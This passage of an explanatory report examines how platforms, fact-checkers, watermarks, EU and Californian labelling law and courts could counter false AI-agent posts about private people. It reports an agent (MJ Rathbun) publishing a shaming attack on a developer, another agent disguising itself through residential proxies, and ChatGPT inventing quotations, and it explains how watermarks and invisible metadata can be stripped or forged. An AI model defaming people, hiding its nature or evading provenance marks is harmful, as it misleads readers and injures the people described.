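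So two out of three flags are wrong, even though the detector correctly classifies 98% of humans. This happens because the base rate, the share of all accounts that are agents, is low. If agents made up 10% of the accounts, the same detector would flag 9,500 agents and 1,800 humans, and about 84% of its flags would be right.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few agents. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% in the original example, the platform would flag only 99 humans, and about 91% of its flags would be right. Or it could keep the first test and run a second one on the 2,930 flagged accounts. If the second test were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, both tests would flag about 903 agents and 40 humans. In practice the errors are likely to overlap, because both tests could flag someone who writes formal English as a second language and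 posts at odd hours.

There is a good argument for asking flagged accounts to show that a human is present, since a person flagged by mistake loses a minute or two. Reddit does this with accounts that behave suspiciously and doesn't plan to verify everybody. The company had been moving towards such checks since the Zurich experiment, and Administrata noted at the time that they might be unpopular with users who value Reddit for its anonymity. However, an operator can pass the check and then hand the account back to the agent.

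A correct flag doesn't mean the platform has found a falsehood either. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 agents have posted something false and damaging about a real person. The detector would flag 2,930 accounts, including nine or ten of those agents. A moderator opening flagged accounts at random would have to check roughly 300 to find one of them. A detector is useful to the builder mainly after he has complained, when it could help the platform decide whether to contact an operator or treat the account holder as the author.

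### Bans by model providers

A social network sees finished posts on its own site, while the company that supplies the language model receives the instructions as well as the text. One customer's requests may show the company that the same person is preparing material for several sites. The company can then close the customer's account, and any agent that depends on it stops working until the operator finds another model.

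OpenAI used this power against two influence campaigns in October 2026. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. They used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The operators' AI-written social media comments seem to have attracted little attention.

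The outlets that printed those articles each saw a plausible freelance journalist, whereas OpenAI could connect the fake identities. But the bans came after publication and didn't remove any of the articles. These were also organised campaigns with a clear pattern of deception. The woman's request for one profile a night is ordinary, and a provider couldn't tell from it that Thursday's profile confuses two men of the same name. To notice the error, the provider would have to fact-check its customers' output, which is a much bigger job than looking for abuse.

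Shortly after the attack on Shambaugh, Larson called on AI platforms to build better safeguards against public shaming by agents. A provider could train its models to refuse to write personal attacks, or to ask for confirmation before an agent publishes an accusation. That would help with agents whose operators keep the default settings, but less with MJ Rathbun, whose operator switched between several providers. A provider that banned the account would have removed only one of the agent's models.

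This type of control doesn't work on open-weight models, because their developers publish the trained parameters, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The developer never sees the instructions and has no account to close. Open-weight models are somewhat less capable than the best commercial ones, but they can still write a blog post about a builder.

The six moderation steps also don't take place if the woman publishes on her own server under her own domain name, because no platform is involved. The builder could complain to the company that rents out the server or registered the domain, but such companies usually can't delete a single page on a customer's site. Their main option is to cut off the whole website, which they may be unwilling to do over one disputed sentence. Neither provider bans nor platform rules can therefore stop an operator who uses a downloaded model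 and hosts her own page. The builder is left with the law and with search engines, which can make the page harder to find.

### The case against banning bots

With detection this unreliable, a platform might prefer to ban all automated accounts. Ilyas Lebleu, the Wikipedia editor who proposed the site's new rule on AI writing, told Reporters' Lab that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". Small sites have even more reason to worry. Digg, a would-be competitor to Reddit, shut down in March 2026 because it couldn't control the bots overrunning it.

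Many bots are useful. X's *About automated account labels* gives examples such as accounts that help people find vaccine appointments and accounts that warn of disasters. Wikipedia has allowed bots since 2002, and one of them uses machine learning to undo vandalism, including libellous edits, faster than any volunteer could. A complete ban on bots would therefore remove some of the existing protection for people written about on Wikipedia.

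Bots can also hold powerful people to account. From 2014, a Twitter account called CongressEdits automatically posted every anonymous Wikipedia edit made from computers in the US Congress, and journalists used it to see what staff were changing. But in 2018 somebody in Congress added senators' private details to Wikipedia, the bot repeated them to its followers, and Twitter suspended it. A rule requiring approval before the bot posted personal information would have prevented this without ending the project.

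A ban would also be hardest on honest operators. If agents that disclose what they are, as MJ Rathbun and TomWikiAssist did, face immediate removal, operators have a reason to tell their agents to pose as people. In the example above, the detector would miss 50 agents, while 1,980 people would have to prove they were human. The second suspected agent on Wikipedia already disguised itself by connecting through residential proxies, which make traffic look as if it comes from a home.

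Narrower bans are easier to defend. Matplotlib's rule requires human involvement only for code submissions and leaves agents free to do other things. A social network could let agents post weather warnings and football scores but require a human to approve anything about a named private person. The network could not detect every breach, but an operator who ignored the rule would have broken a specific promise to it. The network could then more easily suspend the account, and the person harmed could more easily argue in court that the operator had been careless.

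## Fact-checking and correction

Fact-checkers can publish evidence against a false post without knowing who wrote it or getting the host's permission, so their work could help when an agent's operator is anonymous. But they mostly check claims that many people have seen and that public evidence can settle. A false post about a private person usually meets neither condition.

### Five steps, and where private people drop out

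A professional fact-check usually goes like this:

1. **Spotting a claim.** Fact-checkers follow speeches, news and popular posts, and readers send them tips.
2. **Deciding whether to check it.** They look for a claim that is specific enough to test, has spread widely and matters to the public.
3. **Finding evidence.** They consult records, documents and experts, and ask the person who made the claim for its source.
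4. **Reaching a verdict.** PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, chooses among six labels that run from "True" to "Pants on Fire".
5. **Attaching it to the post.** If the platform cooperates, readers see the verdict beside the claim. Otherwise it sits on the fact-checker's own site, where few of those readers will look.

If an agent falsely describes a builder as a convicted criminal, fact-checkers probably won't select the claim for checking, because only a dozen people have read the page and none of them has reported it. Even if the builder reports it himself, an editor with a small staff will probably choose to check a rumour that a million people have seen instead.

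The third step is difficult too. Newspapers don't report that a man has no convictions, so a fact-checker would need the builder's own certificate. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), an encyclopedia written by language models, gives an idea of how much less public evidence there is about obscure subjects. An audit of 20,092 of its claims confirmed 94% of those about the best-known subjects but only 56% of those about the most obscure. However well known the subject, less than 2% of claims were shown to be false, and the auditors' sources could neither confirm nor refute the rest.

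Fact-checkers cannot verify claims about a person's motives, however famous the person is. They could show that Scott Shambaugh followed his project's written policy when he rejected an AI agent's code, but no document could show whether he felt insecure while doing it.

### Writing a falsehood and checking it

Suppose the agent takes one minute to write a profile of the builder that contains ten factual claims. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, assumes that checking a claim takes between 20 minutes and two hours, because the institute found no reliable average. The study values this work at $55.11 an hour, a typical rate for professional editing.

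| Assumed time per claim | Time for ten claims | Cost | Checking time for each minute of writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes | $184 | 200 minutes |
| 1 hour | 10 hours | $551 | 600 minutes |
| 2 hours | 20 hours | $1,102 | 1,200 minutes |

At one profile a night and an hour per claim, this agent would create 70 hours of checking work a week, nearly enough for two full-time employees. A sensible fact-checker would skip the builder's opening hours and check only the conviction, which lowers the ratio to 60 to one. But a reader who doesn't know which of the ten claims is false can't safely check only one.

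### How Community Notes decides what to show

X relies on its users for corrections. Under its Community Notes system, volunteers write short notes on misleading posts and other volunteers rate the notes. A note appears under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

Raters can call a note not helpful, somewhat helpful or helpful, and the software records this as 0, 0.5 or 1, as *Community Notes by X* explains. It then searches for the values that best reproduce all the ratings with one formula, which the blog post *Understanding Birdwatch* (Birdwatch was the system's first name) writes out as:

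predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

- μ is the general level of ratings across the whole system.
- i_u is the rater's generosity, since some people like most notes.
- i_n is the note's own helpfulness, after the other terms have explained what they can.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product raises the prediction when the two match and lowers it when they clash.

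The software infers f_u from a rater's past ratings, without any data on the rater's politics. In practice, the number corresponds fairly closely to the American left-right divide.

In a simplified case, μ is 0.5 and two equally generous raters have viewpoints of −1 and +1. If the first rates a note 0 and the second rates it 1, the software can attribute the whole difference to viewpoint, and sets f_n at 0.5 and i_n at zero. If both rate the note 1, there is no difference to attribute to viewpoint, and i_n rises to 0.5. X shows notes whose i_n exceeds a threshold, so a note that only one side rates highly stays hidden.

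The number of ratings also matters. According to Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, the software pulls i_n towards zero, and only a good supply of ratings can overcome the pull. For illustration, if the pull were as strong as five extra ratings of zero, a note that deserves 0.5 would score about 0.19 with three ratings and 0.45 with fifty. In practice a note needs about ten ratings to appear, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, a paper by the team that runs the system.

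Most notes never appear. R Street Institute examined 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026 and found that X had shown 8.9% of the human-written notes and 18.0% of the AI-written ones. Most of the others were still waiting for enough ratings or for agreement between the two sides. Among notes that got a decision, the median wait was about six hours, and one in ten took roughly 45 hours or more. The wait is measured from when the note was written, so the post had been up for longer.

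Notes that do appear seem to help. Miller and colleagues cite research in which reposts of a misleading post fell by 46% after a note was attached.

### What AI note writers have changed

X has let AI programs write Community Notes since September 2025. Humans still do all the rating, as *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed. The programs quickly became the main source of notes. Early on, Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts had written 5 to 10% of visible notes. In 2026 Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that eight AI accounts were writing half. Miller and colleagues found that the number of notes shown per day grew by 86% over the system's first year with AI writers. X's own program wrote 52% of the notes shown in June 2026.

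Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, centre and right all judged the AI notes more helpful on average. But X showed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI writer could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came after the human ones and collected fewer ratings. The R Street Institute found that X showed AI notes twice as often as human ones, because it compared all notes on all posts, including the many that humans write on posts hardly anyone sees.

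Writing more notes hasn't solved the problem of getting raters to agree on them. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a false rumour about vote counting in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press and California's governor disputed it, and both humans and programs wrote notes, but none passed the rating process. *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (eNCA, 2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found no note on 93.1% of the false claims about the US midterm elections that it identified on X.

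The builder would have trouble finding ten people to rate a note about him. Politics would rarely block the note, since left and right have no reason to disagree about his criminal record. X's program also skips most posts likely to be seen by too few people, to avoid wasting raters' time. It makes an exception for posts on which several users have asked for a note, so the builder could ask his friends to do that. The odds would still be poor, since in June the program considered 8,613 such posts and got a note shown on 206 of them.

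A note also needs a link to a source, and the builder's certificate isn't online. If he posts a truthful denial, no note can be displayed to support it, because X never shows notes that call a post accurate. *Fact-check?* (2026), a study of posts that users had questioned, counted 2,981 such notes, none of which other readers saw. Notes also appear only on X, so one could appear under a post there that linked to the agent's attack on Shambaugh, but not on the agent's blog.

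### Meta's two systems

In 2025 Meta stopped paying professional organisations to check posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the United States, and introduced its own version of Community Notes there. Its professional fact-checking programme was still running outside the United States in late 2026, when the news agency AFP alone was checking posts for Meta in 26 languages.

In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. It is keeping its professional fact-checking programme during the test, and the public can't yet see the notes (Loupia, *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine*, 2026). Meta has suggested that its work with fact-checkers could end, but has given no date (Bell, *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*, 2026). Its Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation,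 has asked it to keep both systems (The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026).

The American figures are hard to interpret. Mündges (2026, *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*) reports that 1.4 million contributors had produced about 50,000 notes in a year and a half, or one for every 28 contributors. Mantzarlis (2026, *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*) found notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had debunked since April 2025, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as under the old programme.

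Both can be true, because volunteers and professionals choose different posts to check. In principle that could help the builder, since a neighbour may know that he has no criminal record, while a news agency in another city has no reason to ask. But Meta's notes also need agreement between people with different viewpoints, so the neighbour could not get one published alone.

### Automated fact-checkers

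A program could check far more posts than any newsroom. On X, people ask the chatbot Grok whether posts are true. *Fact-check?* found that Grok replied after a median of 59 seconds, and that 84.4% of the 29,294 posts people had asked it about had no Community Note of any kind. In recent tests, though, the accuracy of such programs depended heavily on what evidence they could find.

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models thousands of claims that PolitiFact had already checked and asked for PolitiFact's label. They scored the answers with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. Standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 without outside information. Web search improved scores moderately. When the researchers supplied summaries of relevant PolitiFact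 articles, the best model reached 0.90.

That last score is less impressive than it sounds because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The test shows that a model can use a fact-check once somebody has written one, but nobody has written one about the builder. *ClaimCheck* (2025) describes the same problem with another standard test. GPT-4o with web search got 74.6% right on that test, but it often found published fact-checks that contained the answers. ClaimCheck's own system, built on a much smaller model, got 76.4% without using anything published after the claim.

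*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compared nine systems on four collections of claims. The system that did best on one scientific collection scored 0.70 on it and 0.31 on a collection about climate. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points when the systems used evidence chosen by people instead of evidence they had found themselves, so finding evidence was a bigger obstacle than judging it.

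None of these tests used accusations against private people. Two others did include obscure subjects:

- *CoLoTa* (2025) rewrote questions about famous people and things so that they concerned little-known ones. In the worst case, one model's accuracy fell from 84% to 42%.
- *CREATE* (2026) used a language model to judge facts and found that it erred most often on niche subjects. It reported "no verifiable record" of a real musician, Rick McPhail.

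Current models are stronger than most of those tested and would probably make fewer reasoning errors, but they still can't read records that aren't online. DiResta found that many local government websites block automated visitors, so her program often had to wait for a journalist to repeat what an official had already announced. Like the program that couldn't find McPhail, a program that searches for the builder's conviction and finds nothing can't tell whether the accusation is false or is true but left no trace on the web.

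### The Ars Technica retraction

A second set of AI falsehoods about Shambaugh appeared within days of the first. On 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the agent's attack on him that attributed to his blog several sentences he had never written. One was about how hard it will become to separate human intent from machine output.

Shambaugh had not spoken to the site. He pointed out the error on his blog and asked for a correction and an explanation. Readers also noticed the error. The article was online from 2:40 pm to 4:22 pm Eastern time, according to the retraction notice reproduced in MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* (2026).

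Ken Fisher, the editor-in-chief of Ars Technica, then published a note calling the invented quotations "a serious failure of our standards". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes him as saying that the site had apologised to Shambaugh, reviewed its recent work and found no other cases. The site's rules already banned AI-generated material unless it was clearly labelled and used for demonstration.

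Benj Edwards, who co-wrote the article, took full responsibility. According to his account in Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, he was working in bed with a fever and tried an experimental AI tool meant to extract exact quotations. When it failed, he turned to ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's words. Shambaugh had guessed that a chatbot couldn't open his blog, which blocks AI programs, and had made up plausible sentences instead. On 27 February Ars Technica announced that it had finished its review and promised readers a guide to its use of AI, and by the next day Edwards's biography was in the past tense.

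Aftermath objected that Ars Technica had removed the whole article, when newsrooms normally correct an inaccurate article and leave it up. Even so, Shambaugh got a retraction, an explanation and an apology without going to court.

MJ Rathbun apologised too, but it left its attack online and lost nothing by apologising. Ars Technica had readers who might leave, a reputation built since 1998 and an editor whose name was on the note. The agent's operator had an account name that they could abandon at any time. The difference has more to do with what the publisher can lose than with whether a person or a machine wrote the text. An anonymous human blogger has as little to lose as the operator, and a newspaper that ran an agent under its own title would have every reason to correct it. If the woman with the website about builders signs it with her own name, her neighbours' opinion of her may do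 more for the builder than any fact-checker.

Shambaugh also had advantages that the builder lacks. Reporters were already reading his blog, and anyone could easily disprove the false quotations by searching his posts for them.

### When other AI systems pick up the falsehood

The false quotations were newly invented rather than copied from the agent's claims, but they show how one AI error can lead to another. Correcting the first error doesn't necessarily prevent more. A search engine may keep an old copy of the page, other sites may have reproduced it, and a model trained on the original may have learned the claim.

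No one seems to have reliably measured how often chatbots and search engines repeat a false post after its author has corrected it. The nearest evidence comes from the cases of the Munich publishers and James Keene, who complained about false claims in Google's own AI summaries and say similar ones appeared later.

In the test by DeVerna and colleagues, web search helped only moderately, even though PolitiFact's articles were on the open web. This indirectly suggests that publishing a correction is not enough, because the system also has to find it.

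That creates an awkward choice for victims. Shambaugh understandably blocked AI programs from his blog, but a program that can't read his account may have to rely on the agent's version or somebody else's summary. The builder would do better to put his denial, with a copy of the certificate, on a public page that such programs are allowed to read, though he would then have to print the accusation next to his own name.

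## Labelling AI text and tracing the operator

A label on an agent's post could show whether AI wrote it, which agent posted it, and who is responsible for that agent, but it would not show whether the post is true. In the Shambaugh case, readers could tell from the start that the poster was an AI and which agent it was, because the account had a name and openly presented itself as an AI, but they could not tell who operated it. Most existing labelling technology and law deals with whether AI wrote the content.

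### Signed content records

The best-known standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. For a photograph or a PDF, it works like this:

1. The program that makes the file writes a record of how it did so, for example that an AI model generated the image.
2. It computes a hash, a short string of characters that would come out differently if anyone altered the content.
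3. It signs the record and the hash with a secret key.
4. A reader's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If either check fails, somebody has changed the file or the record.

A valid signature shows which company or program signed the record. It does not show whether an accusation is true, and it would not normally identify the operator.

Text is harder to label because it has no obvious place to store the record. A web page can hold one in its hidden code, but someone who copies a paragraph about the builder into a message normally copies only the words. Constable and Hadley (2026) describe C2PA's way around this in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, written for the committee that maintains Unicode, the standard that gives every written character a number. Unicode includes 256 invisible characters called variation selectors, which normally adjust the look of the character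 before them. A byte also has 256 possible values, so C2PA pairs each value with one selector and writes the whole record in invisible characters, which can survive copying and pasting.

Constable and Hadley object that the scheme breaks Unicode's own rules for these characters. According to Docs.rs' *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*, the C2PA specification recommends the method only where no other way of embedding a record is feasible. For the builder, the main weakness is that the record is easily lost. One line of code can delete every variation selector, a website that tidies pasted text may delete them by accident, and anyone who retypes or rewords the accusation produces a copy without the record.

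### Watermarks in the choice of words

A watermark is harder to remove because it is in the words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) described a widely copied method. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, the program uses the previous token and a secret key to split the vocabulary randomly into a "green" half and a "red" half, then makes green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green tokens.

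About half the tokens in ordinary text should be green by chance. The detector measures how far the count G in a text of T tokens exceeds that:

z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

For 1,000 tokens of ordinary text, the expected number of green tokens is 500, and the formula's denominator is about 15.8. If the detector finds 600, z is about 6.3, which ordinary text would reach less than once in a billion times. If another program then paraphrases the post and 520 green tokens remain, z falls to about 1.3. Ordinary text reaches that score about one time in ten, so the detector can no longer distinguish the post from it.

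The score depends on length as much as wording. With the same 60% share of green tokens, a text of 200 tokens scores only 2.8, while one of 400 tokens scores 4, a common threshold. A model also has few plausible tokens to choose from when it writes a name, a date or the title of an offence, so the sentence that harms the builder may carry almost no watermark.

Paraphrasing does not always remove a watermark. Kirchenbauer's team later found in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* that watermarked text was still detectable after people had thoroughly reworded it, though detection took about 800 tokens on average. The post about Shambaugh was longer than that, so a watermark might have survived some editing. But Jovanović, Staab and Vechev showed in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) that, for under $50, an attacker could work out enough of a scheme's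 hidden rules to remove or forge the watermark, with an average success rate above 80%. Forgery is a risk for victims too, since somebody could add a watermark to the builder's genuine denial and then dismiss it as machine-written.

Watermarking is harder to enforce with open-weight models, because the program that runs the model usually adds the watermark as a separate step, and an operator who runs the model on her own computer can leave that step out. Developers can try to train the watermark into the model instead. Gloaguen and colleagues tested such methods in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) and found that the watermarks did not reliably survive common changes to the model, such as further training.

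### What Article 50 requires in Europe

The EU's main rules on labelling are in Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it reads them, though only the Court of Justice can interpret them with authority. Three of the duties could affect an agent that posts about people:

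- Providers of AI systems that interact with people must design them to disclose that they are AI. The guidelines add that an agent should also disclose the person on whose behalf it is acting.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can read, and must make a means of detection available.
- Deployers, meaning those who use an AI system under their own authority, must visibly label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

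An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. It gave providers of systems already on the market extra time, until 2 December, to start marking their output, so the duty has applied to those systems for only a few days.

The marking duty falls on whoever provides the finished AI system, and it may be unclear who that is when an agent is home-made. Article 50 doesn't expressly cover a company that only supplies a model. Open-source systems are not exempt, but the guidelines exempt people who supply free components that are not themselves AI systems. OpenClaw's makers could argue that their program is such a component, since it does nothing without a model. If they are right, the operator who put the parts together may be the only possible provider, and a hobbyist operator is unlikely to build a watermark.

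A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply. It generally requires both a signed record and a watermark. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that loose text, such as a chat reply or words on a website, needs only a watermark, and doesn't need one if it is under 200 tokens. Because text watermarks are less reliable, companies may for now restrict their detectors to verified experts such as authorities, researchers, journalists and fact-checkers. The builder might therefore have to persuade one of these experts to test the post for him.

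The European Commission (2026) reports that about 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Its published list does not include xAI or the Chinese open-weight developers DeepSeek and Moonshot. Each signatory can use its own watermark, so someone checking a post may have to try several detectors. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry. They must also forbid users to remove the marks. Slaughter and May (2026), a law firm, points out that it is unclear who would be liable under the Act if somebody removed them anyway and spread the unmarked content.

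The visible label has an exception that could help victims more than the label does. A deployer can leave the label off if a human has reviewed the text and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. According to the European Commission, the reviewer must at least check the facts, not just correct the spelling or give a quick approval, and the responsible person's identity and contact details should be easy to find. To publish without a label, the woman with the website would have to read the builder's profile, check the conviction, and make her name and contact details easy to find. If she did all that, she would probably never publish the false profile.

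However, the duty to label does not apply to individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The woman would lose this exemption if she regularly earned money from the site, but someone running a "social experiment" in their spare time would probably keep it. She could also argue that one tradesman's profile is not a matter of public interest. The guidelines count consumer safety and law enforcement as matters of public interest but exclude ordinary product descriptions, so a report of a conviction may or may not qualify.

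Authorities can fine those who break these rules up to €15 million or, for larger companies, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is more. Anyone affected can complain to the authorities, but the victim does not receive the fine. A label also does not make a post lawful. Under the guidelines, hosts should ignore labels when deciding whether content is illegal, so the woman could not answer the builder's complaint by pointing to a label.

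### California's laws, and the Shambaugh post

California's bot disclosure law, in force since 2019, forbids people to use a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only if they mean to deceive the person in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. The law does not cover a false profile written for neither purpose, even if the bot poses as a human.

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and later postponed its start to 2 August 2026. The act requires large AI providers to offer a free detection tool and put hidden disclosures in what their systems generate. It covers images, video and audio, but not text.

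The attack on Shambaugh came before most of these rules applied, and Article 50 doesn't require anyone to label older posts. The table shows how the rules would probably apply if an agent did the same thing now and the post reached European readers.

| Rule | Who has the duty | Application to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50, disclosure to people | Provider of the AI system | Covers the agent's comments on GitHub; less clearly its blog, which is not a conversation |
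| Article 50, hidden marks | Provider of the AI system | Covers the post; exempts the code, and the code of practice asks for no watermark on the short comment |
| Article 50, visible label | Deployer acting professionally | Probably does not bind a hobbyist |
| California's bot law | Anyone who uses a bot deceptively for a sale or a vote | Does not apply, and the agent disclosed that it was an AI |
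| California's AI Transparency Act | Large AI providers | Does not cover text |

Only the first rule would have given Shambaugh any new information, and only if the agent had followed the guidelines and named its operator. Naming the operator goes beyond the text of Article 50, which requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI. The duty also falls on the designer, so an operator could still enter a false name or edit the agent's instructions. The hidden marks would not have identified the operator, because the European Commission wants them to record how content was made but not who made it, to protect personal data.

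### Whether AI labels change what readers believe

A label could still protect the builder if it made readers doubt the accusation, but the experimental evidence is mixed. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Altay and Gilardi showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate and were less willing to share them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. It also applied to true headlines and to ones written by humans, so the label didn't help people tell true from false.

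*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments on public policies. The researchers told some of them that an AI had written the text, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The arguments moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference to this effect, although almost everyone who saw a label believed it.

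The two results are compatible because a reader can judge a policy argument on its merits, whoever wrote it, but has to trust the source of a headline. The builder's supposed conviction is more like a headline, so a label would probably make readers somewhat doubtful. The attack on Shambaugh was mostly argument, and readers who knew that an AI had written it still took its side. HIIG suggests that people may consider a machine more objective than a human author with visible interests.

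Neither experiment involved a private person, and slightly reducing readers' belief in a false accusation may not be enough to protect someone like that. Suppose a label cuts a homeowner's confidence in an accusation against a builder from 80% to 50%. She will still hire someone else, because other builders are available and she gains nothing by taking the risk.

Labels can also affect how people read posts without them. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people consider the false headlines without warnings more accurate. The study tested fact-check warnings, but AI labels could have the same effect. If readers come to expect a label on machine-written text and an operator removes it from an agent's post, the post may look like the work of someone who knows the person it describes.

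### Identifying the agent and its operator

Writing on The Shamblog, Shambaugh called for policy on "AI identification, operator liability and ownership traceability", and for platforms to be required to enforce it. He argues that people stay honest partly because others know whom to blame, and that nobody can apply this pressure to an agent that its operator can edit, copy or abandon.

One technical proposal is to have agents sign their web traffic. The operator, or the company running the agent, creates a pair of keys and publishes one. The agent uses the other to sign each request to a website, and the site checks the signature against the published key. OpenAI began signing requests from its ChatGPT agent in 2025. This stops a stranger from impersonating that agent, but the signature identifies OpenAI, not the customer who gave the instructions. An agent running on a hobbyist's own machine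 would need its own key, which would identify the hobbyist only if somebody had checked who holds it.

A public directory could connect keys to names. On 10 November 2026 the Linux Foundation, which supports shared software projects, launched the Agent Name Service. Lopez compares it to the internet's domain name system, which, together with security certificates, helps people find out who is behind a website. But most certificates prove only that someone controls a domain, and many domain owners hide their details behind a privacy service. An agent directory with the same limits would give Shambaugh a verified name for "MJ Rathbun" without identifying the operator.

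To find the operator, he would need a register that checks identities, much as a vehicle register connects a number plate to an owner. It could work like this:

1. The operator proves her identity to a registrar and receives an identifier for her agent.
2. The agent presents the identifier when it opens an account or posts.
3. The host checks that the identifier is valid and displays it beside the post, without learning her name.
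4. If the agent defames somebody, that person asks a court to order the registrar to release the name.

The model provider could also help to trace the operator. It usually has a customer's payment details, and if it keeps logs, it can search them for the text of a post. The European code of practice encourages this kind of logging but does not require it. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several companies' models, so Shambaugh might have had to ask each company.

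*Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, proposes that a government or other trusted body give each person one credential. The holder can use it to prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are, and the website can limit each person to one account. This would make it hard for one operator to run 500 accounts posing as neighbours who all accuse the builder. It would not stop the woman's single website, since she is a real person, and it would not reveal her name, because the cryptography is designed to hide it. A holder could also lend the credential to an agent.

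### Operators who will not register

Someone who wants to destroy a reputation will not register their agent. They can run an open-weight model, publish on their own server or have the agent pose as a human. Hosts could refuse posts from unregistered agents, but they would first have to recognise those posts, and detectors make many mistakes when agents are rare.

This objection is strong against a register meant to stop deliberate smears, but weaker when the falsehoods originate with an agent, because the operator is then more likely to be careless than malicious. Careless people often follow a rule if the software they install handles compliance for them. If OpenClaw had asked for an identifier during set-up, MJ Rathbun's operator might well have supplied one. Someone who has given their name may also supervise the agent more closely.

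Anonymity also has value. An employee might use an agent to publish safety records her company would prefer to keep quiet, and a dissident might use one to translate banned news. A register of their names could leak, or a hostile government could demand it. Such a law would also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a fine against a woman who handed out unsigned leaflets about a school tax, and described anonymity as a shield from the tyranny of the majority.

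A law that made every operator print her name on the page would closely resemble the law in *McIntyre*. A confidential register is easier to defend, because readers see only a number and a judge decides when to release the name. It still burdens people who have done nothing wrong, so legislators might limit it to agents that post publicly without human approval. An operator who wanted to stay anonymous could then avoid registering by approving each post before it went out.

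### How an American court unmasks an anonymous operator

Without a register, the builder has to find the woman through the courts. He sues an unnamed defendant, usually called "John Doe", and asks the court for permission to subpoena the blogging service, which would require it to hand over what it knows about the account. American judges don't grant this automatically, because someone could file a weak lawsuit just to expose a critic.

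Many courts use the test from *Dendrite International v. Doe*, which a New Jersey appeal court decided in 2001. A software company wanted Yahoo to identify someone who had criticised it on a message board. The court set out what a claimant must do:

1. Try to notify the anonymous speaker, for example by posting on the same message board, and allow time for a reply.
2. Identify the exact statements at issue.
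3. Show a valid legal claim and produce evidence for each part of it.
4. Persuade the judge that the strength of the case and the need for the name outweigh the speaker's right to anonymity.

Dendrite lost because it had not shown that the posts harmed it. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court dropped the separate balancing step but required enough evidence to take the case to a jury. Claimants do not have to prove what they cannot yet know, so a public figure does not have to prove actual malice before learning who the defendant is. Patrick Cahill, a town councillor, also lost, because the court held that no reasonable reader would take the anonymous posts mocking his leadership and mental state on a local website as statements of fact.

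Following *Cahill*, a judge could treat the agent's remarks about Shambaugh's insecurity as opinion too and leave the operator anonymous. The builder has a much better chance of identifying the operator, because he can quote a specific accusation and show that it is false. He may also need evidence of harm, which is hard to get if he doesn't know who has read the page.

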